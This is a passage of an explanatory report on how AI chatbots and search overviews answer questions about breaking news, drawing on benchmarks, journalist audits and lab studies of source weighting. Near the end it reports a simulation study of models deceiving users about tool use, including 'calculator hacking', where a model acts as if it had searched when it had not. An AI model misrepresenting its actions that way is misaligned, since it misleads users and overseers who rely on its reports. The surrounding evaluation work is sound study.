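Random guessing would have been right about 17% of the time, so GPT-5 did barely better than chance. One question asked for the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr. and included the false claim that he had died at 84. It was his father, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, who had died. GPT-5 gave the son's birth name as Jesse Louis Jackson Jr. and cited his Wikipedia page. The name was right, but GPT-5 did not correct the claim that he had died.

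The two columns measure different abilities. Claude flagged 78 false premises but chose the correct option only 46 times, so on at least 32 questions it flagged the problem and still chose wrongly. Grok chose correctly on at least 11 questions without flagging the false premise. The researchers attribute this to Grok's strong retrieval. It may also have picked "insufficient information" on some questions because it found nothing that matched.

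Noticing the mistake is arguably the more useful ability for a user. A chatbot that explains to someone that they have confused a father with his son has helped them, even if it then selects the wrong letter. By that standard, Claude did much better than its 46% suggests, and Grok somewhat worse than its 70%.

The researchers invented these errors, unlike the claims in NewsGuard's leading prompts, so no page could exist to debunk them. The chatbot had to notice that the question contradicted ordinary news reports. A user who half-remembers a news alert might well ask something similar. But the sample was small, entirely in English and built by one method, and Suzgun and colleagues describe the results as suggestive, not as a measure of routine use.

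### Limits of the BBC test

The study has no human baseline because, the researchers explain, they could not recruit people to answer the same questions in real time alongside the models. A person with a search engine and a few minutes might have scored 95% or 75%, so the results don't show whether asking a chatbot is more or less reliable than looking up the news oneself.

The scoring also depended on the BBC's version of each fact. One question was how many viewers had watched Bad Bunny's half-time show at the Super Bowl "according to the report", without naming the report. The BBC had written 125 million. Gemini 3 Pro answered 135 million, which counted as wrong. Its answer also mentioned an average of 124.9 million for the whole game and an estimate of 128.2 million for the show, from the ratings company Nielsen. The BBC's figure may have been the audience for the game, in which case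 neither answer was accurate for the half-time show.

Most chatbots probably never retrieved the BBC's articles. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. The BBC restricts access by AI companies, and some may follow those restrictions more strictly than others. Claude still got 90.4% of the questions right, so most of the facts must have been available elsewhere by the time the researchers asked. The high scores are therefore more impressive as a measure of search, but the questions rarely covered stories that only one outlet had.

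Many of the questions were not about breaking news. The BBC's top stories include features and background articles, and the published examples include questions about the average audience of the 1990s drama *Dawson's Creek* and the date a Turkish district was established. Suzgun and colleagues do not report separate scores for questions about developing events, which may have been harder.

Gemini 3 Flash generated the questions, and their phrasing may have favored it, so its small lead deserves little weight. The researchers also tested the models through APIs instead of the apps, so OpenAI and Google's objection to Full Fact's audit applies here too. The scores are for the versions available in February 2026, and companies can change their models or search systems at any time.

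### LiveNewsBench

*LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) introduced a test with harder questions and no answer options. It draws its events from Wikipedia's daily list of major world events. For each event, a program searches about 100 approved news outlets for articles published from 3 days before the event to 11 days after it, then adds articles that Wikipedia cites. This yields about five articles per event.

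OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then writes and answers a question that requires information from more than one of the articles. It answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and the program keeps the question only if the two answers agree. One of the researchers checked the questions that passed every automatic check by hand, stopping once 200 had been approved. About 15% of the questions checked by hand failed.

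The researchers gave 13 models the same simple search program, with a limit of five searches and five page visits per question. Accuracy ranged from 11.0% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B to 84.5% for DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking. Some models did badly for mundane reasons. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, failed to write its search commands in the correct format on 44% of the questions, so its score of 48.0% reflects that problem as much as its understanding of news.

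The choice of search system made a large difference. GPT-5.2 scored 74.0% with the researchers' program and 90.0% with OpenAI's own search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82.0% to 40.0% with Anthropic's service. The companies disclose too little about these services for Zhang and colleagues to explain the differences. The same Claude model had scored 90.4% in the BBC test, also with Anthropic's search. The BBC test was multiple-choice and asked for details that often appeared in a single article, but a gap of 50 points still shows that a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of a chatbot.

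Without internet access, the models got between 3.5% and 21.5% of the questions right. Scores without search were far higher in the BBC test, where the models could choose from five options. Some of the correct answers here were still guesses. When asked which US agency had attacked a dock in Venezuela, many of the leading models named the CIA, apparently because of its history of covert operations abroad. They were right, but such a guess would sound just as plausible if another agency had done it.

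In the search logs, the models on average searched more often than they opened pages, so they often relied on the short extracts in the search results. GPT-4.1 ran 1.7 searches per question and opened 0.6 pages. An extract may omit an article's date, a correction at the top or a satire label. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether relying on extracts caused errors.

They deliberately designed the test to avoid the hardest features of breaking news. The articles can date from as late as 11 days after an event, so reporters have usually had time to correct early mistakes. The list of approved outlets keeps most rumours out of the material behind the questions, although the models could still find rumours when they searched. They also instructed GPT-5.1 to avoid any question whose answer might change. These choices are sensible for a test that needs one correct answer per question, but they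 exclude questions about rising death tolls and suspects the police have not yet named.

The test set covered events from November and December 2025, which the researchers describe as the previous two months of news, so many of the questions were weeks old when the models answered them. Zhang and colleagues are working on an extension for questions whose answers change as events unfold.

### Answers rated by journalists

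Both of these tests score short answers as right or wrong, but a longer answer can contain several facts, a quotation and a link, any of which may be faulty. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, examined whole answers with the BBC and 21 other organisations in 18 countries. Their journalists rated more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

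The main set had 30 questions based on audience searches, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its material where possible. Journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them, and judged each answer by the facts as of the day it was given. They called an issue significant if it could materially mislead a reader or seriously weakened the answer in another way.

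The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45% of answers to ordinary news questions had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included missing links and links to pages that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of the answers, and 14% lacked important context.

The 45% figure is the share of answers with a significant issue, not the share that were false. An entirely correct answer could be counted because it gave no source. Sourcing problems explain much of the difference between assistants. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, roughly twice the rate of any other assistant, and sourcing problems in 72%. All four assistants had accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

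Even 20% looks much worse than the best scores in the BBC test of 2026, but the models were older, and a long answer has more room for error than a single detail. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted those blocks for the study, which made conditions more favourable. The requests were unusual, because most people don't tell a chatbot which broadcaster to use, and asking for a particular source may make it more likely to credit that source wrongly. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, as the report calls for more control over how AI companies use their work.

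The assistants answered between 24 May and 10 June 2025, often weeks or months after the events, but some questions were still difficult. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about how many people had died in the late-March earthquake in Myanmar had significant issues. Of the 30 questions, only one, about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, had a higher rate. The rate was 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

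A death toll can rise for weeks, and articles with the earlier figures stay online. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster, observed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. Even after a breaking story ends, a system can still retrieve a report from the first day and present it as current.

Some answers were out of date, even on widely covered news. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was the pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. Asked about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006.

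Gemini also rejected a true premise. When two broadcasters asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it denied that this had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. In fact, two astronauts had spent about nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. A test with only false premises would miss this kind of error.

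According to the EBU, the journalists' comments suggest that checking a single answer could take several hours. Few people who ask AI a question to save time will spend that long checking the answer.

The BBC had run a similar study with answers from December 2024, which allows a rough comparison over about six months. The share of the BBC's answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%. The choice of questions may explain part of the drop. The second study involved so many organisations that they had to settle the questions further in advance, and the EBU acknowledges that this made rapidly developing stories less likely to be included. However, the first study used paid versions of some assistants, which might have made the later results look worse.

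The EBU does not appear to have published a 2026 round, so it is unclear how newer assistants would perform with the same journalists and criteria. In Full Fact's 2026 benchmark of mostly civic questions, chatbots showed a similar weakness, sometimes presenting outdated information as current or failing to recognise that a policy had changed.

### Before a reliable report exists

All three studies leave out the first hours of a story, when no reliable report exists. Suzgun and colleagues could write a question only after the BBC had published an article containing the answer. Zhang and colleagues also worked from published articles, and the EBU and its partners chose questions that most of the broadcasters had already covered.

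In the Eastholm example, the BBC might have questioned the chatbots about the fire at 3 pm, three hours after the newspaper's correction. The questions in the other two studies would probably have come weeks later. None of the three would have tested the chatbots at 9:50, while the bomb rumour was spreading. Full Fact's before-and-after test comes closer to testing them at that stage.

At 9:50, the most accurate answer to a question about the cause would have been that it was not yet known. In the BBC test without options, an answer such as "I could not find" the information counted as wrong, which was reasonable when the BBC had already published it. The EBU's journalists could judge such answers differently. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini, like the other assistants, had failed to give "a simple and accurate 'we don't know'" and had offered an explanation instead.

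## Experiments on how models weigh conflicting and unreliable sources

A wrong answer from a finished product may have several causes at once. Researchers try to separate them in laboratory experiments by changing one thing at a time, such as the source named above a passage. In most of these experiments, they give the passages to the model directly, so the results show how the model uses a text but not whether a search would have found it.

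### Memory against retrieved text

Early experiments gave conflicting results on what models do when a passage contradicts something they learned in training. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that models tended to keep their learned answer. In 2023, Xie and colleagues found that models often changed it if the passage was convincing.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) argue in *Task Matters* that how a model handles a passage contradicting its beliefs depends on the task and on how plausible the contradiction is. They tested GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They asked each model the same question in several wordings and treated only the answers it gave consistently as its beliefs. They then showed it passages that supported the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answered that a boulder had made the grooves on Phobos,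 a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction might attribute them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to answer from memory alone, it got 89.2% right with a supporting passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and only 33.7% with a plausible but contradictory one. When they told it to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with supporting ones. A plausible page can therefore override the information a model learned in training. A model may also fail to follow a page that sounds absurd, even when the user wants the page's version, which is a problem when the page is true.

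A model's certainty about a fact also affects how it weighs a conflicting source. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) divides certainty into how often a fact appeared in the training data, estimated from Wikipedia page views, and how consistently it was stated there. For facts that change over time, such as who is prime minister, frequency mattered more. If this holds generally, a long-serving leader's name will be especially hard to displace on the day a successor takes over. That might be why three assistants in the EBU study still named Francis as pope, although nobody has shown what those assistants had retrieved.

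It is still unclear how a model settles such conflicts internally. Researchers identified attention heads (small components that direct information through a model) that seemed to favour either memory or the supplied text. But according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues later found that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

A model's memory can protect it from false pages, but only on subjects that memory covers. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) tested 12 search agents, systems that search repeatedly before answering. They replaced the search engine with a program that wrote a new page for each search, and they controlled whether the page was true, was relevant and looked trustworthy. They used 200 questions from HotpotQA, which models can often answer from memory, and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, which models can almost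 never answer that way.

When every page was false, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, but on BrowseComp-Plus, correct answers almost disappeared for all the agents. Breaking news is much more like BrowseComp-Plus in this respect.

Memory may also help models recognise old falsehoods. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), three models rated credible news 2.1 to 2.4 points higher on average than false claims that fact-checkers had already examined. For two of them, the gap shrank by more than half when the falsehoods were newly generated. The new claims also differed in format, so their novelty may not explain the whole change. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o showed a similar pattern, correctly judging 70% of claims from before its training cutoff and 49% of later ones.

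### Reliability, repetition and date

When two pages contradict each other, models take some account of who published them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, places and events, so the models could not rely on memory. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a person's profession. They measured how the probability of each answer changed when they added a source to each table.

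The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Many readers would choose roughly the same order, but repetition could overturn the models' preferences.

The researchers next showed the models a government agency's table and two copies of a conflicting table from a social media user. All 13 models now favoured the user's version, and the probabilities shifted by about 30 percentage points on average. The shift was about 34 points when the two copies came from different users. But when a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government. The models evidently responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

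Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Further training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79% in one small model. Most models also gave little probability to "Can't be answered", although the tables contained too little information to settle the question.

A search engine could remove identical copies fairly easily, but news sites often reword each other's stories. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Naphade in which several paraphrases of one argument could outweigh distinct evidence for another. A rumour rewritten by a dozen sites might have the same advantage.

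A model may recognise that a source is poor and still use it. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote pages about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from the *New York Times* to the anonymous forum 4chan. They gave each page a matching web address and instructed the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often three of the models failed.

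| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only a 4chan page has the answer | 99.5% | 37.3% | 99.2% |
| Give the *New York Times* figure when 4chan contradicts it | 13.0% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| Write a summary without using the 4chan page | 31.2% | 4.7% | 54.3% |

When a newspaper and a 4chan page disagreed, OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose the newspaper, but it almost always repeated 4chan when it had no other source, as can happen in a data void. When the unreliable page came from Reddit instead, 87% of o3's summaries and 63% of Gemini's used it. The summaries are also relevant to news products because a false detail can enter a summary without contradicting anything in the reliable source.

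In another test, Ahdritz and Kleiman inserted contradictory colours for Colin Powell's shirt into real news articles. Gemini rated the Reuters article as more trustworthy than the one from an unknown source, yet answered "I don't know". Newer models may do better on all these tasks, but because a model can rate a source as trustworthy without relying on it, asking a chatbot which outlets it trusts is a poor test of how it will use them.

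Some search agents in *DeepStress* barely reacted to suspicious sources. When the pages were true but came from sites known for fake news, the agent Search-R1 answered correctly 78% to 80% of the time, about the same as with respectable sites. GPT-5 mini at its low reasoning setting became more cautious, declining to answer 22.5% of questions instead of 14.0%. Because the pages were true, this caution led it to give fewer correct answers.

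An invented date can also change a model's choice. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added artificial publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them by relevance. All seven moved passages with newer dates up the list. When comparing passages in pairs, Llama 3 8B reversed more than a quarter of its choices. Favouring newer pages often makes sense for news, but a page's date does not show how old its information is. A site that copies a rumour at noon will look more current than an agency report from 11:00. The experiment tested differences of years, so it is unclear how much differences of hours would affect the rankings.

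There is less direct evidence on whether models favour the page that best matches the question's wording. Schuster and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that models preferred passages that were more relevant to the question, but relevance depends on meaning as well as shared words. In *DeepStress*, relevant falsehoods were harder to reject than unrelated pages. One agent, SpiqaDR, declined to answer 38.0% of the time when all the pages were irrelevant, but only 15.2% of the time when they were relevant and false.

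A source's wording can also influence a model. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models from four families different versions of Chinese headlines. The wording changed how misleading and severe the models judged the news to be. Adding the article's text substantially reduced the effect on severity judgments, which is one reason to be wary of systems that use only headlines, as Apple's notification summaries generally do.

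### Satire without the publisher's name

*Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning* (2018) describes simple classifiers trained on about 60,000 German articles. On a random test set, 98.7% of the articles they labelled as satire were satire, and they found 95.2% of the satirical ones. But a random test set can contain articles from the same publishers as the training set, so a classifier may succeed by learning a publication's habits. In 2019, McHardy and colleagues found that some models relied on superficial cues to the source.

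Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) removed most of these cues in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*. They gave models single sentences from Romanian news and satire sites, without the layout and with names replaced by general tags. They scored the models by macro-F1, which averages performance on satirical and factual sentences. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing would get roughly 50.

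GPT-5 mini scored 71.3 and GPT-6 Luna 68.1. On a smaller set of 391 sentences that mixed Romanian with another language, GPT-5 scored 61.1 and GPT-6 Astra 58.3. GPT-5 mini also labelled 26% to 30% of factual sentences as satire, an error rate that would make a filter discard a lot of genuine news. The test was unusually hard, though, because a joke may depend on a politician's name or on the sentence before it.

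With whole articles, the strongest models do much better. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, asked models to identify the real event, person or phenomenon mocked in articles from The Onion and the Australian site The Betoota Advocate. On the Australian articles, four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged between 1.7 and 2.0 out of 5 with an ordinary prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol 4.5 on a sample of 100. The small models often restated the invented characters and events as fact.

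The task was to explain articles already known to be satirical, so this does not show that GPT-5.6 would spot the same satire in a search result. The small models' weak results are more worrying for phones, which need small models. Another AI model assigned the scores, although its ratings of the joke's target agreed fairly well with those of three human annotators.

Tone can mislead a model even when the facts are right. *Reading with Intent* (2025) rewrote retrieved passages as sarcasm, keeping the facts in some and distorting them in others. Models understood the accurate passages better after another system had made their tone neutral, but this did not help them use sarcasm as a sign of deception. In a prank or a satirical story, the tone may be the only clue that the facts are false. An earlier version of the work, *Emotional RAG LLMs* (2024), found that telling a model to consider the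 writer's intent helped it interpret sarcastic passages, and this method leaves the tone intact.

### Supplying vetted evidence

If models struggle to choose among sources, a company could choose the sources for them. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had given a claim. The main comparison covered 6,137 claims and scored the models by macro-F1, this time on a scale from 0 to 1.

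In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory alone, and versions designed to reason at length scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini, but two Gemini models did worse with search and almost never cited a page. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, scores rose by an average of 233%, with GPT-4o rising from 0.27 to 0.90.

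The average overstates the advantage of curated evidence over search for the best search systems. GPT-4o gained 0.63 from the curated summaries and 0.50 from search, so search provided most of the benefit. The search version of GPT-4o linked to the exact PolitiFact article about the claim in 46% of its answers.

The summaries also made the task much easier, because each one included PolitiFact's verdict. When the system retrieved six summaries, the one about the exact claim was among them 98% of the time. A model could therefore score well by finding the right summary and copying its rating. The experiment shows that models can use a correct answer when they have one, but it is a weaker test of whether they can reach a verdict from raw evidence.

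DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, and they warn that models may do worse on it. In the first hours of a story, there is usually no fact-check to retrieve.

### Five rules applied to one fire

The Eastholm fire can show how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose that at 11:15 someone asks a chatbot what caused the Eastholm ferry terminal fire. The fire happened after the model's training cutoff, and a search returns three texts:

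- a 2019 article on a ferry enthusiast's website, headlined "Fryer caused Eastholm ferry terminal fire", about an earlier fire in the café
- a viral post from that morning saying a bomb went off, which a dozen pages have copied, the latest at 11:10
- a news agency report from 11:05 saying that a blaze at Eastholm's port has injured two people and that the cause is not yet known

| What the system favours | Its answer |
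|---|---|
| What the model learned in training | A fryer, if it learned about the 2019 fire |
| The most reliable source | The cause is not yet known |
| The newest page | A bomb |
| The most repeated claim | A bomb |
| The closest match to the question's wording | A fryer |

Of these rules, only following the most reliable source gives the right answer here. But at 10:20, the same rule would have favoured the newspaper's mistaken report of two deaths. A real model probably combines several of these tendencies, and a small change in the question or the search results could change how much each one affects the answer.

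The table also shows why it is hard to diagnose an error from the answer alone. If the chatbot blames a bomb, it may have favoured the newest page or the most repeated claim, or its search may have missed the agency report. Each fault needs a different fix. For example, removing copies would help with repetition but not with a search that missed the report.

The same difficulty applies to public failures. Grok's false headline about missiles hitting Tel Aviv fits the repetition experiments well, since many people on X were posting about an attack. But Schuster and colleagues tested other models on invented tables, and X has not disclosed which posts Grok used. Their work shows that repetition can make a model choose a less reliable claim, but it does not establish whether this happened to Grok in April 2024. To find out, X would have to rerun the same version of Grok on the same posts, with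 and without the repeated ones, and see whether the headline changed. Companies rarely disclose what their systems retrieved, so outsiders can almost never run such a test.

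## Why tests on fixed content miss these errors

X could rerun Grok on its own posts, and other companies could do much the same with their systems. They also test products before release. Apple and Google both did so, yet their products made notorious errors within weeks of reaching the public. Careless testing is one possible explanation. Another is that a fixed-content test, however careful, measures something different from performance on breaking news. The argument for this has four steps:

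1. A fixed-content test uses past inputs, and its correct answers were settled before the system ran.
2. After release, new events change the inputs, the sources a system can find and often the truth itself.
3. A system's error rate depends on all three.
4. A score on a fixed-content test therefore puts no upper limit on the error rate during a breaking story.

The first step follows from the definition. The Eastholm fire illustrates the second, since the sources went from rumours to a mistaken report to a correction in about two hours. Nobody had died at any point, so only the reporting changed. In other stories the facts change too, as when a death toll rises or a new pope takes office.

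Test designers can easily overlook how little evidence is available when a claim first spreads, because most of the evidence they collect dates from after a story has settled. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, give the example of a claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make a COVID-19 vaccine. Until fact-checkers investigated, no refutation existed because nobody had had a reason to write one. The researchers surveyed datasets used to test automatic fact-checking and found that, in every dataset of real-world falsehoods, the evidence either was too weak to refute the claims or came from fact-checks published later.

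The third step needs evidence, since a system might handle settled and unsettled subjects equally well. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025. A model wrote the claims and human reviewers checked them. Eighteen other models then judged each claim real, fake or ambiguous, using the evidence available three days before the headline, on the day itself, or three days afterwards. The correct verdict was the one the evidence supported at that point, so it could change between dates.

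| | Three days before | Day of the headline | Three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims whose correct label was "ambiguous" | 3,698 | 1,598 | 1,489 |
| Accuracy of GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| Accuracy of GPT-5.1 | 68.4% | 78.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7% | 66.9% | 69.4% |

Llama 3.3 trailed GPT-5.2 by 57 points when given the earliest evidence, because it kept calling claims real or fake when nothing yet supported either verdict. It came within 8 points when given the latest evidence, so a test on settled stories would have shown little of the 57-point gap. Such a test would also have ranked GPT-5.1 above GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 did much better when evidence was scarce.

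The earliest column is an imperfect model of breaking news. Its evidence predates the event, so it tests whether models withhold judgement more than how they handle rumours. A model that called every claim ambiguous would have scored 84%, more than any of the eighteen models tested. The evidence also consisted only of page titles, outlet names and dates. Still, the same model's error rate on the same claims varied considerably with the state of the record, as the third step requires.

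### How the error rate can rise when the system stays the same

A simple formula connects these steps. Let *k* be the state of the record on the subject of a question: settled, conflicting, or lacking any reliable report. Let *w*<sub>k</sub>(*t*) be the share of questions in that state at time *t*, and *e*<sub>k</sub> the system's error rate on them. The overall error rate is then

*E*(*t*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>k</sub>(*t*) × *e*<sub>k</sub>

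The formula multiplies each state's share of questions by its error rate and adds up the results. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| State of the record | Error rate | Share of questions on an ordinary day | Share of questions about a breaking story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 5% | 95% | 20% |
| Conflicting | 20% | 4% | 40% |
| No reliable report | 40% | 1% | 40% |
| **Overall error rate** | | **5.95%** | **25%** |

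On the ordinary day, the three states contribute 4.75, 0.8 and 0.4 percentage points to the error rate, for a total of 5.95%. For the breaking story, they contribute 1, 8 and 16 points, for a total of 25%. The error rate more than quadruples even though the model and its error rate in each state are unchanged. A fixed-content test made up of settled questions would have shown an error rate of 5%.

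Monitoring after release could also miss the change. If questions about the story made up 1% of all questions that day, and one in four of them got a wrong answer, the company's overall error rate would rise only from 5.95% to about 6.1%.

The formula also suggests a better test, which is to measure the error rate in each of the three states separately. The highest rate would cap the overall rate, whatever the mix of questions, and with these figures the cap would be 40%. But it would hold only while new stories resembled the tested ones. A subject without reliable reports might attract a few idle guesses or an organised hoax, like the story that Trump had died of rabies, and a system could handle one much better than the other.

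### How much a sample can rule out

Even if the inputs never changed, a small test could miss rare errors. Suppose graders check 750 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)<sup>750</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.4%. So at 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million summaries. Apple graded 750 notification summaries and its result was far from perfect, so the upper limit on its true error rate is higher still.

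If a sample contains no errors, the highest plausible error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs. To show that errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, graders would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no errors. That is too many for people to check but feasible for AI graders, if they are accurate enough.

In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. AI graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The researchers then compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with those observed after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

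Most predictions came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The least accurate one for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2. They also warn that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. A simulation of that size would miss it about nine times out of ten.

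The study measured how often models misbehaved, not how often they made mistakes about the news. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions. Williams and colleagues also list world events among the reasons past conversations may not resemble future ones.

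### The Oumi analysis of Google's overviews

One of the most widely reported accuracy figures for a news-related product comes from a test on fixed content. At the request of the New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The Times article, republished by the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), reported that the overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

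The article opens with an error that the test could not have included. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a headline about the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when he died. The overview stated that there were "no credible reports" of his death. Directly below it was a *Daily Mail* article about the death.

Oumi's questions came from SimpleQA, a set that OpenAI published in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains the rules for the set. Each question had to be answerable by the end of 2023 and have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. For example, one question is who received a particular engineering award in 2010. These rules make marking easy, but they exclude Hogan's death in July 2025 and every event that was still developing when Oumi ran its searches.

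In the formula's terms, Oumi estimated the error rate for settled subjects. Sources still conflicted on some of those subjects. For example, the overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, citing a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. The museum opened in 1986, and a Jamaican newspaper reported the opening the next day.

The questions were also unusually hard, because their writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. The remaining 9% error rate may therefore be too high for everyday searches and too low for breaking news. The Times applied this rate to Google's 5 trillion searches a year to estimate tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Ortiz points out in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that not every search produces an overview, so that total is hard to determine.

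Google objected that the questions did not reflect what people search for, that the benchmark was full of errors and that one AI had graded another. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the first objection was "somewhat valid" but that outside evaluations were crucial. The second also has some substance, since Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, which could account for up to a third of the 9%.

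Google prefers a checked subset about a quarter of the size. Using it would remove many of the faulty answers but would not add recent events. According to *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), the subset is meant to test the knowledge stored in a model, without search or other tools. Oumi replies that Gemini's scores on the two sets differ by only about 3 percentage points.

GPT-5 judged whether each answer was correct, and Oumi's own model judged whether the cited sources supported it. People checked small samples of these judgements. The overviews became more accurate between the two rounds, but the share of correct answers that their cited sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, making the links less useful for checking the answers.

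In the second round, about a third of individual claims lacked support, compared with 11% in the study by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery. The two studies used different searches, but their different methods probably explain part of the gap. Oumi compared each claim with the passage Google's link pointed to, while Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used the text of the cited page. Oumi acknowledges that Google's model may have drawn on text outside those passages.

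### The event and the kind of error

The argument shows that a test score cannot set an upper limit on the error rate for breaking news, but not that the errors were unforeseeable. In several cases, the kind of error was foreseeable even though the event was not. For example, no one at Apple could have known in mid-2024 that the police would arrest Luigi Mangione, but headlines had been using phrases like "shooting suspect" for decades.

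| Event that nobody could foresee | Kind of error | Test available before release |
|---|---|---|
| The arrest of a suspect in a chief executive's killing | Misreading headline shorthand | Old alerts with compressed phrases |
| An arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister | Reporting a step in a process as its outcome | Old alerts about warrants, charges and semi-finals |
| A basketball player missing all ten shots | Taking slang literally | Fans' posts about earlier games |
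| A false report of missiles hitting Tel Aviv | Treating many posts as confirmation | Posts from an earlier false alarm |
| A hoax about a president's death | Repeating a planted story | A harmless planted story |

Satire was also a known problem before Google's overviews repeated The Onion in 2024. In 2022, Glockner and colleagues published a study of how professional fact-checkers had refuted 75 false claims. In 14 cases, the fact-checkers mainly showed that the claim came from a source that was not credible, such as a satirical article.

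A company that wants to find a foreseeable error has to test for it specifically, because a random sample may contain too few examples. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of news alerts use risky shorthand and a model misreads a tenth of those. A random sample of 750 alerts would include only seven or eight with risky shorthand, and there would be a 47% chance that the model misread none of them. A test on 200 alerts chosen for their shorthand should produce about 20 errors. The company could then multiply the error rate in that test by the 1% share to estimate how often users would see such a mistake. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures, in which evaluators oversample risky cases and then correct for the oversampling.

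A kind of error is easier to name after newspapers have reported it. A list drawn up in 2024 might have included satire and slang but missed the risk of combining several alerts in one summary. Broad simulations can help catch errors that nobody thought to list. "Calculator hacking" was new when it appeared in GPT-5.1, and the OpenAI researchers later found that an automated review of simulated replies would have caught it before release.

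### Replaying a story hour by hour

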